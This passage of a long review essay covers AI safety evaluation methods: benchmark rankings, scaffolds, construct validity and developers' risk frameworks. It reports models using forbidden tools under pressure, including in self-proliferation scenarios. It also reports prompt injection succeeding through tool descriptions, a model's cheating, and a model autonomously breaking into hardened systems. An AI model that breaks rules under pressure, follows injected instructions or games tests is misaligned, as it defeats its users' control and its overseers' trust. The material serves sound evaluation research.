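| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 49 | 60 | 68.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8 | 63 | 68 | 75.2 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 31 | 71 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 58 | 77 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Mean | 18.6 | 29 | 40 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

Every model does worse under pressure, which raises the mean score from 18.6% to 46.9%. The order of the models changes less, and the rankings without pressure and at full pressure correlate at 0.64. Most of the disagreement comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which falls from third safest to second least safe. Without it, the correlation is 0.87. Scores varied by only about a point between repeated evaluations, so chance can't explain Gemini's fall.

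The ranking after one message correlates with the final ranking at 0.93, and the ranking after four messages at 0.99. Stopping early would therefore be enough to rank these models, but it would underestimate how often some of them fail. GPT-4o's score more than doubles between the fourth message and the twelfth.

The correlation of 0.64 overstates how well a model's behaviour without pressure predicts its behaviour under pressure, because scores are cumulative and a run that fails at the start also counts as a failure at the end. It is fairer to compare only the runs that had not yet failed when the pressure began. By a rough calculation from the published scores, the share of those runs that later failed correlates with the no-pressure score at 0.41, or 0.66 without Gemini 2.0 Flash. Neither figure is precise, because there are only twelve models.

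As pressure increases during a run, a model also gets more chances to use the forbidden tool, because it has 12 turns before the first pressure message and up to 156 in total. For GPT-4o, more than 90% of failures came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the pressure matters. Comparing these runs with equally long ones that used neutral messages would show how much the pressure matters.

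Asking the models about the rules would not have ranked them usefully. When Sehwag and colleagues asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered no in more than 99% of scenarios on average. The models identified the rule about equally well but differed in whether they followed it.

Giving the forbidden tool a harmless name raises the mean score at full pressure from 46.9% to 64.2% but barely changes the ranking (ρ = 0.93). The score for o4-mini almost quadruples, from 15.8% to 59.3%, but the model drops only from third place to fifth. An evaluator who used only the alarming names would have ranked o4-mini roughly correctly but greatly underestimated how often it breaks the rule.

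### The same models fail in every domain

Sehwag and colleagues describe safety weaknesses as highly specific to a domain. Their results support this for how high the models score, but not for how the models rank against each other.

| Domain | Mean score | Mean, harmless name | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 34.1 | 52.2 | 3.7 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 72.7 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
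| Chemical security | 43.5 | 63.2 | 7.9 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 77.2 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Self-proliferation | 52.8 | 71.5 | 8.8 (o3) | 90.5 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Cybersecurity | 55.5 | 70.0 | 14.7 (o3) | 86.0 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Both the lowest and highest scores occur with the alarming tool names. Biosecurity has the lowest score for all twelve models, whichever name the tool has. Cybersecurity and self-proliferation have similar scores, and their order reverses when the name changes. All these scores are for full pressure, so they don't show whether the domains would rank the same way without it.

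The models rank almost identically in the four domains. Correlations between domains, calculated from the scores for alarming names, range from 0.88 to 0.99. The kind of pressure also matters little, since the same four models are safest under all six kinds.

This is far more agreement than the persuasion tests or agent-safety benchmarks showed, but it may come largely from the method. Every domain uses the same scenario, in which a safe tool fails and a forbidden one would work, and raises the pressure in the same sequence. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the domains are different traits measured by one method, which can itself produce strong correlations. The score may reflect a model's general readiness to break a rule when stuck, rather than anything specific to biology or hacking. If so, testing one domain would be enough to rank models on this benchmark, but the ranking might not carry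 over to a biology test with a different design.

The results also cover only models from 2025 and earlier. Scale AI's public leaderboard, *PropensityBench* (2025), lists the same twelve models and was last updated in November of that year.

### The same attack by two routes

Changing how an attack reaches a model has nearly the opposite effect. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran 13 models on AgentDojo, the benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. They placed the same hostile text either in a tool's output, where most tests put it, or in the description of the tool given to the model. The user's task, the attacker's goal and the check for success stayed the same.

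On average, the attack succeeded 37.5% of the time through tool output and 31.5% through the description, a difference of six points. The differences for individual models were far larger. The success rate rose from 8.8% through tool output to 74.6% through the description for Gemini-3-Flash, but fell from 54.9% to 6.8% for GPT-4.1.

Thirteen models form 78 pairs, and 35 of these pairs (44.9%) changed order between the two routes. If there were no ties, the other 43 kept their order, which gives

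τ = (43 − 35) / 78 = 0.10.

The 95% interval for the share of reversed pairs is 39.7% to 52.6%, equivalent to a τ between 0.21 and −0.05. Knowing which of two models is safer by one route therefore predicts which is safer by the other little better than chance.

That interval appears to reflect uncertainty from the test cases, not from the choice of models. With 13 models, τ has a standard error of about 0.21 when two rankings are unrelated, so a different set of models might have shown moderate agreement. But one unusual model can't explain the result. Gemini-3-Flash is in only 12 of the 78 pairs, so at least 23 of the reversals don't involve it.

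The share of reversed pairs also varies between AgentDojo's four groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Reversed pairs | Share | τ, if no ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 30 | 38.5% | 0.23 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 38 | 48.7% | 0.03 |
| Banking | 43 | 55.1% | −0.10 |
| Workspace | 45 | 57.7% | −0.15 |

Noise probably causes some of these reversals, especially between models with similar scores. But a model's weaker route seems fairly stable across tasks. Sakib and colleagues used three groups of tasks to identify each model's weaker route, then checked that choice on the fourth group, where it was correct in 76.9% of cases.

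For most models, a conventional test that attacks only through tool output slightly understates the danger. Its median shortfall in attack success, compared with the worse of the two routes, is 1.4 percentage points. The mean is 9.1 points, mostly because the test misses serious vulnerabilities in Gemini-3-Flash (65.8) and GPT-5.4 (29.4). Since an attacker can choose the route, the ranking by worst route may be the most useful one. It reverses 15 of the 78 pairs in the tool-output ranking (τ of about 0.62).

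The choice of route also affects which defences appear to work. Repeating the user's request, or marking outside text as untrusted, greatly reduced attacks through tool output but left models more exposed through tool descriptions. A filter that examines the descriptions reduced attacks through both routes. A developer who tested only attacks through tool output could conclude that a partial defence had solved the problem.

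### Tests that adapt to the model

PropensityBench and the two-route study give every model the same cases. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compares that approach with one that uses each result to decide what to test next. In the second approach, a language model called the challenger writes a test, the target responds, and a third model judges the response. The system first covers a wide range of risks. It then devotes a larger share of its tests to areas where the target has failed, while still trying categories it has little evidence about. It also varies the setting, language and format to avoid repeating one successful attack.

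For every target with a baseline, the adaptive tests found a higher failure rate and a higher average risk than replaying fixed prompts did. This held for both agents with simulated tools and models that only produce text. Sometimes a target handled the original prompt safely but failed when the challenger placed the same risk in a different context.

The adaptive tests use different probes from the fixed tests and deliberately concentrate on weak points, as Zhang, Lv and their colleagues acknowledge. These higher rates therefore don't show that the targets fail more often in ordinary use. Two targets also receive different tests, so their scores can't be compared as scores on a common exam can.

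Switching from a fixed test to an adaptive one can reverse a ranking, as an invented example shows. Suppose model A fails 10% of tests in each of ten categories, while model B fails 60% in one category and none in the other nine. A fixed test that covers the categories equally gives A a failure rate of 10% and B a rate of 6%. An adaptive test that makes half its attempts in the model's weakest category and divides the rest equally among the other nine gives A 10% and B 30%. B is therefore safer than A when requests are spread across all the categories, but less safe when an attacker looks for a weak point.

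The ranking can also depend on the models that run the test. CART found different evidence with different pairings of challenger and judge, and good challengers were not always reliable judges. When another model reviewed the judgements, it usually agreed on whether a response was a failure, but agreed less on the reasons and the severity. A comparison of two targets therefore needs at least the same challenger and judge for both. Evaluators could also give every model the same test by collecting the successful attacks on all the targets and running the whole collection on each of them.

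### Separating the model from its scaffold

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much an agent's score depends on the model and how much on the scaffold, the software around the model. It analyses 22 benchmarks. Nine of them form the main dataset, which contains 29,923 runs of 54 models and 13 scaffolds on ordinary tasks such as programming, web navigation and customer service.

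Their method comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational testing that divides the variation in scores among its sources. Here the sources are the model, the task, the scaffold and their combinations. Let σ_M² be the variation between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. Let σ_MT² be the variation that arises because some models do better on particular tasks, σ_MS² the variation that arises because some models suit particular scaffolds, and σ_e² the remaining variation. With n_t tasks and n_s scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

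reliability = σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MT²/n_t + σ_MS²/n_s + σ_e²/(n_t·n_s)).

A scaffold can change the ranking only if it helps some models more than others. A scaffold that helps every model equally raises all their scores by the same amount and keeps them in the same order, so the formula doesn't include a scaffold's average quality.

Adding tasks may not help, because it shrinks the second and fourth terms in the formula's denominator toward zero but leaves σ_MS²/n_s unchanged. Suppose σ_M² is 1 and σ_MS² is 0.5. However many tasks are added, reliability can't exceed 1/1.5, or 0.67, with one scaffold, 0.80 with two, or 0.89 with four.

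The estimates differ greatly depending on what the evaluator wants to rank.

| What the ranking compares | Reliability across benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fixed combinations of model and scaffold | 0.935 to 0.994 |
| Underlying models | 0.148 to 0.841 |

A leaderboard may therefore show quite reliably which complete system is best but be poor evidence of which model is best. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree under two different scaffolds. Agreement ranges from 0.151 to 0.852 across benchmarks, so the choice of scaffold hardly matters on some but determines much of the ranking on others. With the available scaffolds, adding even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking by at most 0.097.

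These estimates are uncertain because each of the nine benchmarks has only two or three scaffolds, and many combinations of model and scaffold are missing. Results may also differ between dangerous-capability tasks and customer service or programming tasks. Even for dangerous-capability tasks, an evaluator who wants to know what a particular attacker's system can do needs to test only that system, with its single scaffold, but finding out which model is most dangerous in anyone's hands requires testing several scaffolds.

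Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks, rather than one, would raise the reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. This helps when measuring broad competence as an agent, but not when ranking models on cyberattack alone, because averaging over many kinds of task removes whatever is specific to cyber.

### When the scaffold removes the answer options

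Scaffolds can also alter the questions. The preregistered study *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with plain access and with three scaffolds. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a task into parts, sends each to a separate model call and combines the answers. It lowered safety scores by 7.3 points.

Most of that drop came from a change in question format rather than from the use of agents. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it almost always left out the answer options, so the models were answering an open question. A version that kept the options recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss. When the comparison used the same answer format throughout, the effect of the scaffold disappeared.

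The author tested answer format in a second preregistered experiment with five models. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on the three safety benchmarks and of correct answers on the two controls.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | 33.7 | 53.3 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 83.0 | 99.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3 | 85.0 |
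| Factual recall about AI (control) | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| MMLU (control) | 85.4 | 76.2 |

Models look safer with open answers than with multiple choice on all three safety benchmarks. This is unlikely to be because open answers are marked more leniently in general, since scores on the controls stayed level or fell, but a judge might still be lenient about bias in particular. On BBQ, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 8.4 points with multiple choice to less than 2.5 with open answers. Multiple choice appears to distinguish between the models, but with open answers they all score so near the top that their order means little.

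The three scaffolds each improved the average sycophancy score by a little over two points, but some models changed much more. With the map-reduce scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% non-sycophantic answers to 32.2%, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Opus's lead over Llama 4 shrank from 38 points to about 2.

The study attributes 0.4% of the variation in results to the type of scaffold and 19.3% to the choice of benchmark. This is compatible with Hardy and colleagues' findings, because a scaffold with almost no average effect can still change the models' ranking if it helps some models and harms others, as it did on sycophancy. A scaffold also has much less opportunity to affect results on questions with short answers than on long agent tasks.

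The author goes further and argues that no overall safety score built from these benchmarks could be reliable, because the estimated reliability of such a score is zero. But the interval around that estimate runs from 0 to 0.752, so the score could be anywhere from completely unreliable to fairly useful. The study has other limitations. Three of its five directional predictions failed, and the author built the test software with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, though the main conclusions held with Opus left out. None of the benchmarks measures a dangerous capability, and many tests of such capabilities already use open answers or tasks. The findings apply most clearly to multiple-choice biology questions, where a scaffold could similarly change what the models are answering.

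Simple software errors could have distorted the results just as much. A bug in the program that extracted multiple-choice answers produced a false 48-point gap on one benchmark, and the scores looked plausible until the author read individual responses. Detecting refusals by keywords, a common shortcut, would have created or reversed five of the findings.

### One model, one benchmark, three results

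Government institutes have had the same problem. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre each tested the same model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used the same style of prompt, with eight worked examples, but got different results. According to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, the institutes traced the differences to how their programs extracted answers and how many tokens they let the model write.

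GSM8K is a very simple test because each problem has one numerical answer. If three expert teams get different results on it, published scores for two models on a cyber or biology test may also differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

The institutes compared results for only one model, so the exercise shows that scores can change but not whether rankings can. Similar faults might affect all models equally, but they can also change the order, because a token limit penalises models that write at length and a strict parser penalises those that format their answers unusually. The length limit in one of the persuasion tests did reorder models. Scoring rules can have a similar effect, as METR showed by counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in three ways.

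*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists two later joint exercises by the international network of institutes, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025 and one on agents in July 2025, and found none published since. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports on the July exercise, in which Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. It focuses on problems of method and treats the models' scores as secondary. For fraud and leaks, the institutes tested two models as agents in nine languages and used two others as judges. Two models can be ranked in only two ways, so even complete agreement between the institutes would have been weak evidence that they rank models alike.

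## What fifty-six benchmarks measure, and the part general capability plays

Most of the comparisons described so far covered fewer than ten tests. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. With that many tests, they could check whether benchmarks that share a label agree more than benchmarks with different labels.

WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards, is the only one of the 56 benchmarks that tests hazardous knowledge. The others cover subjects such as reasoning, bias and refusal, and none involves tools or more than one turn. The study is therefore indirect evidence about dangerous-capability tests, but it shows how reliably a benchmark's name indicates what it measures.

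### Sorting and comparing the benchmarks

Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks whose creators described them as measuring similar things. This gave four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven safety concepts: refusal, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias. Some groups combine different kinds of test. "Unsafe behaviour", for example, includes WMDP, which tests knowledge, and two question sets about a model's tendencies, so weak agreement within that group would not be surprising.

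They then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model barely beat the median one. On the other four, the ranking depended on whether models followed the answer format. One of these required a single-word reply, although the correct answers to 52 of its 1,000 questions were routes such as "west north". Forty-seven models got all 52 wrong.

For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, the team calculated Spearman's ρ between the model rankings and averaged it within and between concepts. For the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, it also compared individual answers, using a simpler version of the item response formula in FUSE:

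P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

As before, θ describes the model and b describes the question. For each pair of benchmarks, the team hid 20% of the answers and fitted the formula to the rest in two ways. One version gave each model a single θ for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate θ for each. The team then used AUC to compare how well the two versions predicted the hidden answers. AUC is the chance that the formula rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If separate θ values predict no better than a shared one, the two benchmarks probably measure much the same thing.

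| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Both on knowledge | 0.002 |
| One on reasoning, one on knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability concept (average) | 0.012 |
| Both on reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both on refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety concept (average) | 0.032 |
| One on refusal, one on over-refusal | 0.062 |

### Safety benchmarks agree less than capability benchmarks

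Tests of the same capability concept rank models much more similarly than tests of the same safety concept do, with a difference in mean ρ of 0.29. Many pairs of tests for refusal, safety detection or bias have correlations near or below zero. The difference in mean ρ is 0.21 among the 27 models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among the 26 later ones, so older models don't explain it.

The capability concepts are hard to tell apart because, with summarisation excluded, benchmarks of different concepts correlate as strongly on average as benchmarks of the same concept. The individual answers are consistent with this, since a shared trait predicts a reasoning test and a knowledge test about as well as it predicts two reasoning tests.

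Refusal and over-refusal are the clearest case of tests that differ as their designers intended. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so their scores on the two concepts correlate at −0.42. The large gain from separate traits is harder to interpret, because a shared θ can't represent two scores that move in opposite directions, even if one underlying trait, such as caution, drives both. Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores for this reason when comparing them with capability, but don't report doing so for refusal and over-refusal.

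All the gains in the table are small on a scale from 0.5 to 1. Their published intervals are very narrow, but they come from resampling questions and don't account for the choice of models.

### Shared format and a bias test that tracks reasoning

Campbell and Fiske warned that tests can agree because they share a method, and this seems to be true of scores from some of the bias benchmarks. Several of these benchmarks score gender and race separately. If they measured gender bias and racial bias, the gender scores from two different benchmarks should agree better than the gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Instead, the scores from the same benchmark agree better, with a mean ρ that is 0.72 higher.

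For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues also ran a regression that predicts the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they share a concept and whether they share a format. With three formats (multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers scored by an LLM judge), the coefficient is 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When the formats are grouped only by whether an LLM judge does the scoring, the format coefficient rises to 0.526 and the concept coefficient falls to −0.058.

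The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because every benchmark in this subset with an LLM judge is a refusal benchmark, and only one refusal benchmark lacks a judge. The regression can therefore hardly separate the effect of using a judge from the effect of testing refusal. The one refusal benchmark without a judge is multiple-choice, and it ranks models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests. This favours the format explanation, but a single test can't show how large the effect is.

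To check whether a benchmark has the wrong label, the team compared its average correlation with two groups of tests, ignoring the sign:

relabelling score = mean |ρ| with the proposed concept − mean |ρ| with the current concept.

A positive score favours the new label. BBQ, a bias benchmark, includes questions such as which of two people is strong, given only that both go to the gym. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, so a model can fail through prejudice or poor reasoning. Relabelling BBQ's accuracy measure from bias to reasoning scores 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Relabelling OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, as a measure of any of three capability concepts scores between −0.62 and −0.52, so the method doesn't favour relabelling every safety test.

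The reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models similarly, so the BBQ result may show that the score tracks general capability rather than reasoning in particular. The threshold for this result was also low, because the bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic reported BBQ accuracy as their only bias benchmark when they released GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so readers may have mistaken a gain in general capability for a reduction in bias.

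### Why capability benchmarks can support a single index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found strong agreement among 17 capability benchmarks (or 15, according to its description of the method). The median rank correlation is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch uses this agreement to justify its Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which places model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, but a high correlation is expected because those benchmarks are its inputs.

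These findings are compatible with Desai and colleagues' results. Epoch's correlations cover only capability benchmarks, and Desai and colleagues also found that such benchmarks rank models similarly, however the benchmarks are labelled. The weak agreement they found was among safety benchmarks. A single index can therefore summarise capability benchmarks well without showing anything about refusal or manipulation.

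Epoch's correlations are also high partly because its models differ so much in age. One of its benchmarks, METR's time horizon, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), which almost any test would put in the same order. The standard formula for restricted range shows how much this can matter. If two tests correlate at r, and an evaluator keeps only models whose scores on one test are spread u times as widely as before, the expected correlation is

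r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.73 and half the spread, r′ is 0.47. The formula applies to ordinary correlations and a straight-line relation, so 0.47 is only a rough estimate of the correlation Epoch would find among models released in the same few months. Some pairs of benchmarks also share as few as five models, so their individual correlations are very imprecise.

### One factor or several

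Researchers have used factor analysis to try to count the abilities behind benchmark scores. This means looking for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could produce the observed correlations between scores. A common way to decide how many factors to keep is parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size.

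Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this method to 96 model configurations with scores on twelve benchmarks. The first factor accounted for 79% of the total variance, as much as 9.5 of the twelve benchmarks. The second accounted for only 0.91 benchmarks' worth, below the 1.57 expected from random data, so Zhu kept one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Both papers took their scores from the company Artificial Analysis, so neither independently confirms the other.

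Analyses of other data find different numbers of factors. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but parallel analysis allows up to three. Kearns (2026) kept five factors in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. All these analyses suggest or allow for a dominant general factor. They differ on whether the remaining variation has a stable structure, and the answer depends on the benchmarks, the models and the rule for keeping factors.

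Zhu also tested this question by predicting each benchmark from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, the average explained 77% of the variation in scores and the three factors explained 81%. This small gain was statistically significant with the linear methods that fitted best, but the average predicted better with methods based on decision trees. The benchmarks may therefore contain some structure that a single index misses, even though no second factor passes the usual test.

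*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using individual answers from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. A general factor alone predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.90, and adding a specific factor for each benchmark raised this to 0.95. Six unrelated factors without a general one also reached 0.95 but reproduced the correlations between questions less well. Many of the models are variants of a few base models, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

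In Zhu's data, release date explains about half of the variation in models' scores on the general factor. Adjusting for date lowered the proportion of the benchmarks' shared variance that the factor explains from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the interval around this drop includes zero. The adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are better in many ways at once.

A dominant factor doesn't show that one ability causes all the scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations. In the "deep" one, a single ability drives performance on unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" one, developers work separately on many abilities and improve them all at once. The analysis also found a borderline second component, on which Anthropic's Claude models score highest. A high score reflects stronger performance on agent tasks than on vision and advanced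 mathematics. This pattern matches what Anthropic is thought to prioritise, which slightly supports the contingent explanation.

If the deep explanation is right, a general index should predict a hazardous skill that nobody has tested, whereas under the contingent one a developer could raise or neglect that skill independently of general capability. Epoch suggests checking whether a new benchmark of something unusual, which models could not have seen in training, also correlates with the general factor. Such a benchmark is hard to find because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data.

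### The charge of safetywashing

The concern that safety benchmarks merely track capability took its current form in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which uses its title word to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. The paper combined twelve capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, using the weighted sum that captured the most variation (71%), and correlated these scores with a range of safety benchmarks. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means safer behaviour.

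| Benchmark | What it tests | ρ with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Questions whose text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Questions whose text doesn't | −0.37 |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | Resisting harmful requests | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
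| WMDP | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely followed capability. Pairs of capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. Tests of whether a model can identify what is right tended to follow capability, while tests of how it behaves often did not. The team warned against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation. BBQ shows why, since one half of it correlates positively with capability and the other half negatively.

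Later work only partly supports the criticism. Desai and colleagues found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with tests of other safety concepts, but the average difference is only 0.04. In the persuasion comparison, agreement was already weak, and correcting for capability removed less than half of it.

Capability can also relate differently to different outcomes. Across the same 20 models, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models did better on retail tasks but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks, although the link with blackmail and leaks weakened as the team added models. Capability also correlated positively with resistance to jailbreaks, whereas Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations. The two studies used different attacks and models, and developers of the most capable models may since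 have invested more in safeguards. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a correlation from 2024 still holds.

### When tracking capability is a fault

A benchmark's correlation with capability is a fault if a developer presents the score as evidence of something else. A model that scores higher on ETHICS may only be better at recognising the expected answer, so the gain is poor evidence that it will behave better. Sometimes a different scoring rule solves the problem. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, correlated with it at 0.96, while calibration error correlated at only 0.20.

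A test of dangerous ability is expected to correlate with general capability, since a model that knows more biology will usually know more hazardous biology too. Ren and colleagues didn't consider WMDP prone to safetywashing, because more capable models get worse safety scores on it. When WMDP is scored for hazardous knowledge rather than safety, their result is a correlation of 0.81 to 0.88 with capability. A weak correlation would be more puzzling and might mean that capable models are refusing to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions that Desai and colleagues asked. Because they counted refusals as wrong, it could not score above 33.4% whatever it knew, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

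The drawback of a high correlation is that the test adds little to a general index. Its extra value lies in the exceptions, such as a model with more hazardous knowledge than its general capability would predict. Finding these requires a very reliable test. If a test has reliability R and correlates at r with a perfectly measured capability score, the reliability of what remains after removing capability is

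(R − r²) / (1 − r²).

This is 0.79 when r = 0.87 and R = 0.95. If R is 0.80, the conventional minimum, it falls to 0.18, and most apparent exceptions would be noise. A test can therefore be reliable enough to rank models on hazardous knowledge but nearly useless for showing which ones score higher than expected.

There is less reason to expect propensity and safeguard scores to rise or fall with general capability. A strong link is a reason to check whether the test rewards models for understanding the question or counts a failed attempt at harm as safe behaviour.

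### Invalid tests or a concept with several parts

Weak agreement between tests of the same concept may mean that some of them are invalid. The BBQ result and the split of bias scores by benchmark support this reading, because the scores follow something other than the concept the tests are meant to measure. If so, a developer could choose whichever test makes a model look best, and averaging the tests would mix useful scores with irrelevant ones.

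The concept may also have several real parts. Desai and colleagues compare this with the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs of health that need not correlate. Refusing a plainly harmful request, resisting a jailbreak and recognising unsafe text could likewise be separate skills that all matter. If so, dropping the tests that disagree would remove information, and a high average could hide a serious weakness in one skill.

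Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations they report can't show which of these readings is correct. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers need a theory of which abilities should correlate before they examine the scores. Otherwise, they can explain almost any pattern afterwards by dividing the concept differently.

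A direct test would name the parts in advance and measure each with at least two formats and two scorers, following Campbell and Fiske's scheme. If the parts are real, tests of the same part should agree more than tests that share only a format. If the tests are invalid, dividing the concept more finely won't restore agreement, and scores will correlate by format or not at all. Wang and colleagues' two tests of harmful compliance, which agreed despite their different formats, come closest to the first pattern.

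Deliberately changing a model would provide stronger evidence. If developers removed its knowledge of virology, for example, its scores should drop on every valid virology test, whatever the format, and stay roughly level on cyber tests. A virology test whose score didn't drop would probably be measuring something else. This method would not require dozens of models, but the evaluator would have to check that the model had lost the knowledge and not just learned to refuse.

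## Choosing which capabilities and methods to test

Developers have to choose tests and act on the results before anyone has settled what the tests measure. They usually begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and the steps involved. They then choose tests that match the threat model, and need a rule for turning the scores into a decision about release or safeguards.

### How developers and regulators choose

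The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how the industry body's members test for severe risks. Most assessments take one of the forms below, and each form depends on an assumption.

| Assessment | What the developer does | What clears a model | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Compares its scores with an earlier model's | It is weaker than a model already judged safe, or similar to one with adequate safeguards | Benchmarks rank models by danger |
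| Bottleneck | Tests a skill that experts think attackers lack | It can't supply the skill | The experts chose the right skill |
| Threat simulation | Has people work through much of an attack in harmless form, with and without the model | It makes little difference | The trial is large and realistic enough to reveal a difference |

Developers can start with the relative comparison, which takes the least effort, and continue only if it leaves concerns about the model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broad capability, so that a few scores can replace separate tests of many dangerous skills. This is reasonable for a model well behind the frontier, because capability benchmarks mostly give consistent results for such models. It is less reliable for models of similar ability and a poor guide to refusals or propensity.

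The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to assess four main risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. Companies set their own thresholds, which must be measurable and refer to what a model can do. The code doesn't prescribe a test for any of the four domains, so two companies can comply using methods that rank models differently.

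Developers' frameworks differ on whether to include manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its danger thresholds, and said it would handle the risk through usage rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the framework's categories as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that could cause severe harm by substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

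The persuasion comparisons partly support both companies. The tests rank the same fifteen models so differently that a threshold set on any one test is arbitrary. But people do change their views and give money after talking to models, so weak tests don't justify ignoring the risk. A threshold based on a measured effect on people would be easier to defend, if the developer first chose which effect matters.

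### OpenAI's verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, its highest cyber threshold. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that threshold. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

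Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws, but that score alone was inconclusive because Astra may have memorized some of the flaws during training. OpenAI therefore added flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The most direct evidence came from tests in which experts supervised Astra without giving it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a browser build that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

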